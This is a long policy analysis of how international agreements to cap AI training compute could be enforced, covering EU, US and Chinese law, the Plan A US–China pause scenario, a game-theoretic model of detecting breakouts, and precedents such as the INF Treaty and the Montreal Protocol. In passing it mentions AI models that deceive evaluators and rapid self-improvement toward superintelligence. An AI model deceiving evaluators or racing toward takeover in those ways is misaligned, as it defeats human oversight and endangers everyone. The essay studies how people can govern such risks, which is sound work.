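Suppose an American company trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in Texas, in breach of a compute agreement, and then sold access to it in Europe. The AI Act does not cap training compute, so the Commission could not fine the company for the size of the run. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the cap in the MIRI draft, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties to test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Commission could demand the company's records of how much compute it had used, fine it for lying about them, and order the model off the European market if an evaluation found a serious risk. To punish the run itself, the EU would have to write the agreement's cap into its own law.

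The Commission has the same powers over a Chinese company that sells in Europe, but they may have less effect. A company with few European customers and no European assets has little to lose, and the Commission would struggle to collect a fine from it. If the company had published the model's weights, a recall order could stop it from offering the model but could not delete copies already downloaded.

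The Commission could do almost nothing against a secret government project. The undeclared cluster in Guizhou from the earlier example sells nothing in Europe. The Act also exempts AI systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a Pentagon project in Texas would be equally safe from penalties.

Acting against American companies would also have drawbacks for the EU. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg suggests that the new proceedings could raise tensions further. If the Commission banned a leading model, European businesses would lose access to it, while its developer would keep its customers elsewhere.

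### American and Chinese rules

Congress has not given the federal government a general power to license or halt AI training. States have passed weaker laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but they need not hire an auditor. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

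New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state can punish a federal project, because the US Constitution bars states from regulating the federal government's operations.

The US government can move faster when it uses powers that Congress granted for other purposes. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter in June 2026 telling it to treat its newest models as subject to export control, and that the company withdrew them from public release. Anthropic's own model, Claude, drafted most of that part of the article, which may be a reason for caution, but the passage cites a Bloomberg report on the letter. Dodge and Hochberg describe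 the letter as too vague to show whether it covered the models or their use. Even so, it seems to have got two models withdrawn without a trial, but it did not stop any training.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord under which each company is to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Breaking it may still carry an indirect penalty, because the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, and has sued firms that broke their published privacy policies. A company that advertised an audit that never took place might face a similar case. Because such a case would punish false advertising, a company that openly abandoned the accord would escape this penalty.

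China's binding rules let officials see more of how a model was made. Under its interim measures for generative AI, a company may have to file its service with regulators and pass a security assessment before launch, and regulators can inspect its training data and algorithms. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that these duties apply to companies that provide AI services to the public in mainland China. They do not cover a laboratory that trains a model and keeps it in-house, and may not cover one that only publishes the weights. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 recommends that developers check safety during training, and it mentions models that deceive evaluators or improve themselves, but it is only guidance.

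| Rules | Who enforces them | Largest fine | Can they take a model off the market? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, in the EU |
| California | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York, from January 2027 | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| China's interim measures | Cyberspace regulator and other agencies | Set by other laws, such as those on data | Yes, by suspending the service in China |
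| White House accord | Nobody | None | No |

None of these rules limits the compute a developer may use. To join an agreement, each government would need a new law making an unauthorised training run an offence, whether or not anyone released the model.

### Penalties on researchers

A researcher can be easier to deter than a company, because the researcher can go to prison, while a company's fine falls on its shareholders. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department required "US persons" to get a licence before helping to make advanced chips at factories in China. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, as well as anyone in the United States. Wilful violators face up to 20 years in prison. Within days, ASML responded to the threat of prosecution by telling its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

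The rule depends on nationality, which people can change. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese equipment maker AMEC, had been an American citizen, but the company's annual report for 2024 listed him as Chinese. A similar rule for AI could keep Americans out of a forbidden training run in Guizhou, but it would not cover the Chinese engineers, who would probably be most of the staff.

China has tried to control where its researchers go. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, fearing that they would reveal secrets or be detained by the US government. Other press reports said that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. These measures were meant to protect China's technology, not to limit it, but under a compute agreement they could also keep a witness from leaving the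 country.

The MIRI draft would have each government set up an agency to keep track of researchers working near forbidden subjects and punish those who break the rules. Scher and colleagues set no fixed sentence, but write that penalties may need to be severe and cite the prison terms for leaking American nuclear secrets. They think monitoring is feasible because the group is small. From the 2,708 contributors listed for six leading models, they estimate that the top companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical. Attendance at top AI conferences is much higher, at about 70,000.

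American and Chinese officials could interview these researchers, track their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The earlier draft from If Anyone Builds It would also track researchers' whereabouts. Scher and colleagues would let the researcher's home government oversee the interviews, to prevent misconduct by the foreign officials. But an engineer in a secret Chinese project is unlikely to confess to an American with a Chinese official in the room.

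The draft protects employees, contractors and officials who report violations in good faith, as well as their relatives. It cancels any contract that would silence them, treats retaliation as a violation of the treaty, and obliges parties to offer asylum and safe travel. There are American precedents. A 1949 law let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their families, and a 1992 law set aside 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union. The 1951 Refugee Convention might not cover AI whistleblowers without an amendment, so the paper suggests a supplementary agreement.

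These protections are weakest for whistleblowers whose own government wants to punish them. If China imprisoned an engineer for reporting the Guizhou cluster, the complaint would go to the Executive Council, where China has a veto. Asylum would help only if the engineer could leave the country, which is hard for a researcher whose employer holds his passport. I suspect the promise of asylum would matter mainly to people already abroad, at a conference or a foreign laboratory.

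### When the government ordered the work

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then expanded its weapons programme to employ tens of thousands of people. The West got its best account of the programme in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Leningrad institute, defected to Britain. Moscow admitted the programme only in 1992. Soviet courts would not have punished Pasechnik's colleagues for work the state had ordered, and no foreign court did so afterwards.

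The same would largely apply to an AI researcher who violated the agreement for her government. Her own government would reward her. Another government could charge her under its own law, but it would have to catch her before it could punish her, and she could claim the immunity that international law often gives to people who act for a state. In 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies, but none of them has stood trial.

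An international court is also unlikely to help. Scher and colleagues suggest in a footnote that parties might extend the definition of crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately seek to build superintelligence at humanity's expense. The International Criminal Court tries individuals for such crimes, but neither the United States nor China has joined it, and either could veto a referral from the Security Council. The proposed definition would also miss most researchers, who presumably expect their work to benefit people.

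The remaining penalties are visa bans and frozen bank accounts. A government can impose these within days, without a trial and with little harm to itself. They would matter to a researcher who wanted to publish, travel or work abroad one day. Someone who had agreed to spend years in a secret military laboratory has probably given up those prospects already, so the offer of asylum is likely to do more good than the ban.

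### The asymmetry objection

American opponents of an agreement argue that it would bind only the United States. Dodge and Hochberg write that treaties have the force of law in America and allied countries, so companies there would more or less obey. In China, they argue, the Communist Party would make sure that nobody obeyed. Beijing could therefore sign and use American restraint to catch up, as McBride and Thierer also feared. Dodge and Hochberg compare this with German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control. They conclude that Washington should refuse any agreement and instead deny China chips and equipment.

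The Soviet biological programme is good evidence for this objection, since the United States had given up its own offensive programme in 1969. But the objection treats two situations as one, and they call for different answers. The Chinese leadership might want to comply with an agreement while a company or province cheats, or the leadership might be cheating itself.

In the first situation, China has strong powers. Regulators halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start in November 2020. The next month they opened an antitrust investigation into its affiliate Alibaba, and less than four months later they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion. The Commission has been slower even to open a case against OpenAI. China also shut down illegal producers of CFC-11, a banned gas that damages the ozone layer.

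Local officials are a weaker point in Chinese enforcement. They gain from investment and growth, and some have protected factories by falsifying pollution data. In 2016 officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into air monitors to improve the readings. A court convicted them the following year, after the case had drawn the central government's attention. A province that had built its economy around data centres might likewise protect a local AI company. Chinese enforcement is uneven and depends on the central government's priorities at the time, but it can be harsh when those priorities call for it.

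Dodge and Hochberg are right that if China's leadership is cheating, no Chinese regulator or judge will stop it. But they are too confident about the United States, because an American court can't enforce most treaty duties unless Congress has first put them into law. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the convictions of 51 Mexicans whom it had not told of their right to consular help. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that the ruling did not bind American courts, and that the president could not order Texas to comply. Texas executed one of the men, José Medellín, that August.

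A US president can decline to enforce even a clear statute. Congress voted in 2024 to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. President Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and TikTok stayed in business for a year before a sale went through. An administration that wanted an American company to continue a forbidden training run could do the same. If the run was a government project, the administration could classify it and ask judges to dismiss lawsuits on the ground that they would expose state secrets.

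Private companies don't always obey either. Dodge and Hochberg themselves report that Chinese entities sought access to restricted American chips through cloud services, and that customers in China whom OpenAI had banned could still use its models through Microsoft.

The remaining asymmetry has more to do with secrecy than with courts. An American president who ran a hidden programme would have to keep it from Congress, reporters, opposing politicians and several thousand engineers who can change jobs and talk to the press. Chinese leaders would have fewer people to fear. This is a good reason for Washington to reject an agreement that relied on each side to police itself. It is a weaker objection to an agreement that put foreign inspectors in the data centres, because they could report what they saw without waiting for a Chinese or American prosecutor to act.

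## A US–China pause in which the penalty is that the other side resumes

If Chinese inspectors found a forbidden training run in Texas, China could respond by restarting its own AI laboratories. This is enforcement by reciprocity, in which the injured party stops complying too and the violator loses the head start it was cheating to get. The injured government decides for itself whether a violation occurred and needs no council vote or help from a supplier, so it could probably act within weeks. Resuming has a serious drawback, though, because it puts that government back in the race it joined the agreement to escape.

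Reciprocity makes sense only between rivals of roughly similar strength. If a small state hosted a forbidden project, the United States and China could resume development, but this would hardly trouble the small state and would end the pause for everyone. The same goes for a company that hides a training run from its own government. But if the United States or China is accused of a violation, reciprocity may be the only penalty that the accused country can't veto.

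### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for such a pause is Plan A, a scenario that a group of American forecasters published in July 2026 in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. They present it as a recommendation, not a prediction, and Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes their call for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown". In the scenario, the two governments make a deal in 2029, without which superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. They let AI advance under a shared ceiling, pause in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

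The deal depends on controlling chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that the other side can audit. The forecasters think each country could be confident that at least 98.5 per cent of the other's chips were in these centres. They calculate that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

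The 98.5 per cent figure looks optimistic for China. The remaining 1.5 per cent of its compute would be only about 30,000 H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips is 660,000. The forecasters would trace chips outside the big data centres through the manufacturers' customer records, but those records don't show where smuggled chips end up. Many smuggled chips are probably in large buildings that satellites can see, but to reach 98.5 per cent, China would have to declare nearly all the smuggled chips or American intelligence would have to find them.

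Plan A has no equivalent of MIRI's Executive Council. Each government would regulate its own companies and check on the other's. In an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, compared this to American and Soviet planning in the Second World War, when officials who distrusted each other were in constant contact. He imagined hundreds of people in each government calling back and forth. That might clear up misunderstandings quickly, but if the two governments still disagreed about whether a violation had occurred, each would have to act on its own judgement. The forecasters give something like Plan A a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening.

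The penalty in Plan A is harsher than resuming development. Kokotajlo explained that after several years of a deal, the world will have far more compute than when the race stopped, perhaps ten or a hundred times more. If the deal then collapsed and the race restarted, it would go much faster than the race the deal had prevented. He therefore wants the governments to destroy the data centres built since the deal if it breaks down, so that both sides return to roughly where they were.

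Forethought, a research group broadly sympathetic to the plan, describes how this would work in its critique *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The United States would put nearly all its data centres somewhere China could easily strike, such as Mongolia, and China would put its own in a place like Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working without regular messages from the rival government. The forecasters call this arrangement Mutually Assured Compute Destruction.

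### How much detection deters a breakout

A government considering cheating would want to know how likely the other side was to find out in time. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a mathematical model of a pause like Plan A's, in which the only penalty is that the other country restarts. The model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. These roles are generic, but they fit the United States and China.

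If the leader stops, the follower needs longer than six months to catch up. Much of its progress comes from copying the leader, and the closer it gets, the less there is left to copy. Suppose that the follower's own research moves it forward by a fixed amount *a* each month, and that copying closes a share δ of the remaining gap *G*. It then catches up after

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months. If copying supplies about 80 per cent of the follower's progress when the leader stops, this comes to twice the original lead. Gan takes the six-month lead and a catch-up time of 12 months from the AI Futures Project, and infers that copying supplies 81 per cent of the follower's early progress. The 12 months are the leader's chance to respond, so they are the response window for a breakout by the follower.

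In the model, survival is worth 1 to each country, and control of the new technology is worth another 4, which the two split evenly unless one breaks out successfully. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do.

| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Value |
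|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Each country would do best by cheating undetected, but it would rather that both paused than that both raced. Now suppose that inspectors and intelligence agencies turn up proof of cheating at random times, at an average rate of *m* findings a month. The chance of at least one finding within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−mw). A cheater ends up with 1.0 if the rival finds out in time and restarts, and with 3.2 otherwise. It does better to comply as long as

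2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)).

Subtracting 1.0 from both sides leaves 1.5 ≥ 2.2 × e^(−*mw*), so *mw* must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Gan calls this number ξ (xi), and it measures how tempting a breakout is. Monitoring deters a breakout when *m* is at least ξ/*w*.

With a 12-month window, that means 0.383/12 = 0.0319 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. At this rate the leader would discover a breakout in time in only 32 per cent of cases, and the other 68 per cent would succeed. This is still enough to deter a breakout, because a 68 per cent chance of winning (worth 3.2) and a 32 per cent chance of losing the agreement (worth 1.0) are together worth 2.5 on average, which is what the country gets by complying.

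Both countries also have to accept the burden of monitoring. Gan assumes that it reduces each country's payoff by 27 × *m*, where *m* is the monthly rate of findings. Before that reduction, cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country would accept more than 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings a month. Even at that rate, a breakout at the start of the pause would succeed 51 per cent of the time. Cutting its chances to 10 per cent would take 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the most that either country would accept. The model shows when a calculating government would choose not to cheat, but if that government cheated anyway, the other country would be in serious trouble.

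### Why the agreement runs out of time

In the model, as in Plan A, both countries keep adding compute during the pause, and the total doubles every six months. A secret project that starts late in the pause therefore has more compute than one that starts early, and needs less time to reach the leader's frozen position. The gap between the two countries' models stays the same, so an observer who looked only at the models would not see this change. Gan's results for the follower show how fast that time shrinks.

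| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of cooperation after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 the countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring that a pause requires. The monitoring they need equals the monitoring they will pay for when the window is 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. The window shrinks to that length at month 18.9, but Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years.

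If monitoring cost half as much, the countries would need a window of only 3.45 months, and the agreement would hold until month 31.8. By then, the 36-month pause assumed in the example would end on schedule before a cheater could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would need a window of 13.79 months, longer than the 12 they start with, so they would never agree to pause.

According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A estimates that the equipment would add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre, after an initial outlay of less than $10 billion. But equipment inside declared data centres can't detect undeclared ones, so the governments would also have to pay for intelligence work and challenge inspections.

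These dates assume that the injured country restarts as soon as it learns of the violation. If restarting takes one month, the agreement holds only until month 14.8, and if it takes two months, only until month 10.9. So a procedure that delayed the response by two months, for instance while a council heard both sides, would shorten the agreement by eight months.

### How much to trust the dates

Gan describes the dates as consequences of the chosen inputs, not estimates of how long a treaty would last, and says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control. The risk levels and the price of monitoring are also illustrative. Changing any of them moves the date, sometimes by a year or more. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would end at month 10.9.

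The model calculates the window only for cheating by the follower, and keeps it fixed at 12 months throughout for cheating by the leader. But a secret American project would also gain from growing compute, so that window should shrink too. Gan tests this by assuming that an American breakout becomes decisive once it achieves as much progress as a full-speed project makes in its first 12 months. China's window then closes faster than America's, and the agreement ends at month 12.4. To cheat successfully, the United States would still have to hide the project from Chinese inspectors, but China might have less time to act than the main example suggests.

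The window for catching China may also be shorter than 12 months. In the main example, the follower does its own research at 13 per cent of the leader's speed. The model assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so America's sixteenfold advantage in training compute would put China's own research at about a quarter of the American speed. The closest case in the paper is a follower at 27 per cent, for which the window starts at 9.1 months and the agreement lasts until month 8. The comparison is rough because chips are only one part of a country's research capacity. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement could not start unless monitoring became cheaper.

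The model also assumes that the leader has lost as soon as the follower passes its frozen position. Yet in the same calculations, even if the leader waits out all 36 months while the follower cheats, it still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6, because the follower slows down once it is ahead and has nobody left to copy. So if the winner is whoever first builds AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, the follower gains little by cheating. The short window matters only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps for cyberattacks. Beijing and Washington might well believe that it is, and deterrence depends on what they believe.

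How long the agreement lasts also depends on how power would be divided after a race. If the leader expected to win 55 per cent of control instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperation, and the agreement would last only until month 10.8. At 60 per cent it would last until month 2.9. China has so much less compute that its leaders might expect to lose a race badly. Astral Codex Ten gives this as a reason for China to want a deal, since a deal would enforce a tie. In Gan's model, though, the expected winner of a race also gets the larger share under cooperation, so an agreement that only preserved the American lead would tempt China to cheat. Plan A would solve this problem by letting China nearly catch up, but it would be hard to persuade Washington to accept that.

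Gan finds that the agreement could extend to month 25.5 if both countries also promised the same amount of safety research and inspectors checked it, because the pause would then be safer and therefore more valuable. The model leaves out repeated renewals, which could make governments more cooperative because they would have future agreements to lose. It also leaves out false alarms, which would make cooperation harder because they could lead one country to restart against a rival that had kept its word.

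### Would the injured country really restart?

Resuming AI development endangers the country imposing the penalty as well as the violator. A government that believed an AI race might kill everyone would have to make that outcome more likely to carry out its threat. If its rival doubted it would follow through, the threat would not deter it.

With the values above, restarting is still better than waiting. A country that goes back to racing has a 60 per cent chance of surviving with half of the control, which is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Subtracting 0.6 for extra development costs and 0.2 for the added risk to its survival leaves a net gain of 0.4 over waiting.

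But those values assume that a race carries a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe. In the AI Futures Project's example, unrestrained development carries a 75 per cent risk for a single country, and Gan calculates that a race between two would carry an 80 per cent risk. At that level the leader would rather let the follower overtake it than restart, and the follower would know this. No amount of monitoring could then deter a breakout, because the leader would not act on the evidence.

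The threat to resume becomes believable after 6.1 months, because by then safety research has made a race more survivable. At the standard monitoring cost, the agreement holds from that point until month 10.4. The two governments would probably need some other penalty to keep the pause going for the first six months.

Reducing the danger creates the opposite problem. If unrestrained development carries a 25 per cent risk, the leader would restart without hesitation, but a pause is worth so little that the countries stop paying for it after about three days. At half the monitoring cost, they continue until month 5.3. So the penalty works best if both governments regard a race as very dangerous but survivable. It fails for a government that shares MIRI's view that superintelligence would mean extinction, because resuming would be close to suicide. Still, a rival could not be sure that leaders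 would stay passive, because they may overstate their willingness to restart or simply get angry. Nuclear deterrence has relied on that kind of uncertainty for decades.

Plan A calls for destroying data centres to make a collapse less dangerous, but this makes the penalty even harder to carry out. Forethought points out that fear of retaliation supports nuclear deterrence, because it stops countries from attacking, but would undermine Plan A. The plan relies on China destroying American data centres if the United States cheats, and fear of losing its own in return would discourage China from doing so. To stop the United States from rebuilding quickly, China would also have to destroy chip factories and much of the industry that robots had built. Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against American export controls on its chips, and the pressure against destroying most of the economy would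 be much stronger.

China would have another reason not to carry out the penalty. In the scenario for 2040, it has a little over half as much compute as the United States. Both countries also keep older chips in storage, out of reach of the penalty, in proportion to what they owned before the deal. According to Forethought, destroying everything else would leave China with a tenth of America's compute. China would therefore fall further behind whichever country carried out the penalty. This would make Washington's threat more believable than Beijing's, even though the terms look the same for both.

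The destruction would also have to happen fast. Suppose AI systems would have taken a year to improve themselves to superintelligence without a deal. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute would make this process about five times faster. Forethought calculates that compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, so the process would take about two weeks if it began in 2033 and less than a day if it began in 2040. A president who spent a weekend consulting advisers might decide too late. Forethought suggests that governments could let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. Few governments would accept this, and a false alarm would be disastrous.

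A simpler solution, which Forethought leans towards, would be to stop building data centres and chip factories for as long as the pause lasts. This would remove the cause of the shrinking window in Gan's model, since a secret project launched in the second year would have no more compute than one launched on the first day. However, companies would have less compute for customers, and Forethought thinks that making AI more capable through better software is probably less safe than doing it with more chips, partly because the resulting systems may be harder to understand. Software advances also leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. But if the main worry is that the agreement will break down, a limit on hardware seems worth these drawbacks, at least at the start, because governments can lift it later much more easily than they can destroy data centres already built.

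### The INF Treaty and New START

The United States and Russia have used reciprocity as a penalty twice in recent years, and both times they moved slowly. Astral Codex Ten cites the two countries' expired nuclear arms treaties as the clearest precedent for the collapse of a deal like Plan A. The earlier breakdown of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is at least as relevant, because it began with a secret violation.

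The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. American officials believed the tests had begun around 2008. Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of violating the treaty too, including with missile-defence launchers in Romania that Russia said could fire cruise missiles. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, and its commission for resolving disputes could act only if both countries agreed.

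For more than three years Washington relied mainly on diplomacy. It withheld most of its evidence to protect its intelligence sources, and named the missile, the 9M729, only in late 2017. That December it restricted exports to two Russian companies involved in the programme. In December 2018 NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the accusation, and the United States gave Russia 60 days to comply. Washington suspended its own obligations in February 2019, Russia did the same, and the American withdrawal took effect on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile of its own.

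About six years passed between the first suspected tests and the public accusation, and another five before the United States left the treaty. The penalty did not bring Russia back into compliance. By 2017, according to American officials, Russia had already deployed the missile. The Trump administration had another reason to leave, because China had never joined the treaty and had built many missiles of the kind it banned, so it isn't clear that Washington would have withdrawn over the Russian violation alone.

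New START collapsed differently. The treaty took effect in 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. The two governments suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. The United States declared Russia in violation on 31 January 2023. Three weeks later President Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty, though it would keep to the numerical limits.

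The American response was a textbook countermeasure. By 1 June 2023 the United States had stopped sending Russia data on its nuclear forces and notices of missile movements, and had revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. It announced these steps in advance and said it could reverse them if Russia complied again. It stayed within the treaty's limit on warheads. The steps did the United States little harm and did not restart an arms race, but Russia did not return to compliance. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor.

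By Gan's figures, a government that responded as slowly as the United States did to the INF violation would act only after the three-year pause had ended. The New START response came four months after the formal finding. If a government took that long to restart its laboratories, the window would have to be almost 11 months at the start of a breakout. Interpolating between the paper's figures suggests that the agreement would then last only about four months.

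But Washington and Moscow could wait safely, because each had thousands of nuclear warheads and a few dozen extra cruise missiles did not threaten either one's ability to retaliate. The United States moved much faster when the danger seemed immediate. In October 1962, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba eight days after an American spy plane had photographed Soviet missiles there. The slow response to the INF violation is therefore weak evidence that a government would be slow to answer an AI breakout that it took seriously. It is better evidence that governments would be slow to act on disputed findings, because intelligence agencies need time to become confident and leaders need more time to persuade allies. Gan's model leaves out this delay, since every finding in it is true and public as soon as it arrives.

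Open obstruction is easier to judge. Washington knew in August 2022 that Russia was refusing inspections, yet it took nearly six months to call this a violation. A compute agreement could avoid that delay by stating in advance that if a party shuts inspectors out of a data centre for more than a few days, the other may resume development at once. This would stop a party from drawing out an argument about access to gain the months it needs, but it would not help detect a hidden site like the smelter in Guizhou.

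## Ozone and trade treaties: penalties through trade

A government that resumes AI development to punish a violator brings back the danger it wanted to avoid. A government that imposes a trade penalty instead, such as refusing to sell chips to the violator, loses some income but does not make a catastrophe more likely. Two existing regimes rely on trade penalties: the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which states phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members limit their tariffs and other trade barriers.

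### Trade bans and money

The ozone layer shields life from ultraviolet radiation. CFCs, once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, damage it wherever they are released. When one country gives up CFCs, every other country benefits too, so each is tempted to leave the effort to the rest.

The protocol makes staying out expensive by restricting trade with non-parties. Under *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties in January 1990 and stop exporting them to non-parties in January 1993. They also agreed to ban imports of listed products that contain CFCs, discourage exports of the technology for making CFCs, and end subsidies for such exports. A non-party can be exempted from the trade bans if it meets the protocol's limits and reports its data. South Korea, a big exporter of refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992,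 and the threat to its exports seems to have been a major reason.

The parties also considered banning goods made with CFCs that no longer contained any, such as electronics. They decided this was not feasible, because a customs officer can't tell whether a factory cleaned a circuit board with CFCs. A ban on importing AI services from a violator would run into the same problem, because the buyer of a chatbot can't see how much compute went into training it.

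Besides threatening trade penalties, the parties created the Multilateral Fund in 1990, which pays the extra costs that developing countries incur in complying. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, after rich countries had agreed to pay. In 2023 the parties approved just under $1 billion for the fund over three years, their largest contribution so far, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). The protocol now has 198 parties, so there are almost no countries left to exclude from trade for staying outside it.

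In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett explained why trade bans mattered so much. There is no world government to make states keep a treaty, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. The members must also want to impose any penalty when it is due.

A simplified version of Barrett's model shows how hard this is. Suppose there are 100 identical countries. Cutting emissions costs a country 10 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 4. A country that cuts alone loses 6. Three countries that cut together receive 12 each and pay 10, so each gains 2. None of the three will leave, because the other two would then receive only 8 each and would stop cutting. But a treaty with four members would lose one, because each member gains 6, while a member that left would still receive 12 from the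 other three without the cost of cutting. Membership therefore stays at three, although each country would gain 390 if all 100 took part.

A country that leaves any treaty with more than three members comes out ahead by 6, because it saves a cost of 10 and loses a benefit of 4. If losing its trade with the members costs it more than 6, it stays. A trade ban by three countries might not cost that much, but a ban by most of the world would, so the treaty needs a large membership from the start. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least 11 states accounting for two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption had ratified it. The threat of a trade ban was also believable, because if members had kept trading with outsiders, CFC production would have moved abroad and undone the members' own cuts.

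But ozone was an unusually easy problem. Barrett cites an American government estimate that the United States would have gained about $1.4 trillion by cutting CFCs on its own, at a cost of $21 billion. Neither the American nor the Chinese government thinks it would benefit overall from capping compute on its own.

### A procedure that begins with help

States that have joined are instead subject to the non-compliance procedure in UNEP's *Annex IV*. Any party that doubts another's compliance can write to the secretariat with evidence. The secretariat has two weeks to forward the complaint to the accused party, which has at least three months to reply. A committee of ten elected parties, which usually meets twice a year, then looks for an "amicable solution". A party can also report itself. The committee can gather information on a party's territory only if that party invites it.

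The accused party may not take part in drafting or adopting the committee's recommendations, a stricter rule than any in MIRI's later draft treaty. But the annual meeting of all the parties makes the final decision, in practice by consensus, though its rules allow a vote. According to UNEP's *Annex V*, the meeting can offer assistance, issue a caution, or suspend some of the party's rights under the protocol, including the right to trade.

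The parties had used this procedure for more than 30 years before they suspended anyone's rights. The case concerned North Korea and HCFCs, weaker ozone-depleting chemicals that replaced CFCs. In 2019 North Korea consumed 72.27 tonnes, weighted by the damage each chemical does to ozone, against a limit of 70.2. UNEP's *Decision XXXII/6* notes that the Multilateral Fund had by then approved about $23.6 million to help the country comply. North Korea promised to end production by 2023 and cut consumption to 33.2 tonnes. In 2023 it reported producing 24.77 tonnes and consuming 57.76. After three cautions, the parties banned all HCFC trade with it in November 2025. UNEP's *Decision XXXVII/12* keeps the ban in place until North Korea complies or the parties decide otherwise.

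The penalty came six years after the first violation and cut off almost no trade. According to UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non‑Compliance Procedure* (2026), no party had reported exporting HCFCs to North Korea since 2021, and a few had imported small amounts from it. North Korea called the ban "wholly unacceptable" and blamed UN sanctions over its weapons programmes, which had stopped the aid it needed for new equipment. The committee responded by asking for a study of those sanctions and suggesting an online workshop. North Korea makes its own HCFCs and was already cut off from most trade, so the other parties had little more to withhold.

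### CFC-11: who detected, who pressed and who punished

CFC-11 was a common ingredient of insulating foam for decades. Under the protocol, new production for such uses should have ended everywhere by 2010. Old foam and refrigerators would keep leaking the gas, but a little less each year.

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the concentration of CFC-11, measured at remote sites around the world, had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as before. Because CFC-11 breaks down at a known rate, they could estimate that global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, and other pollutants in the same air suggested a source in eastern Asia.

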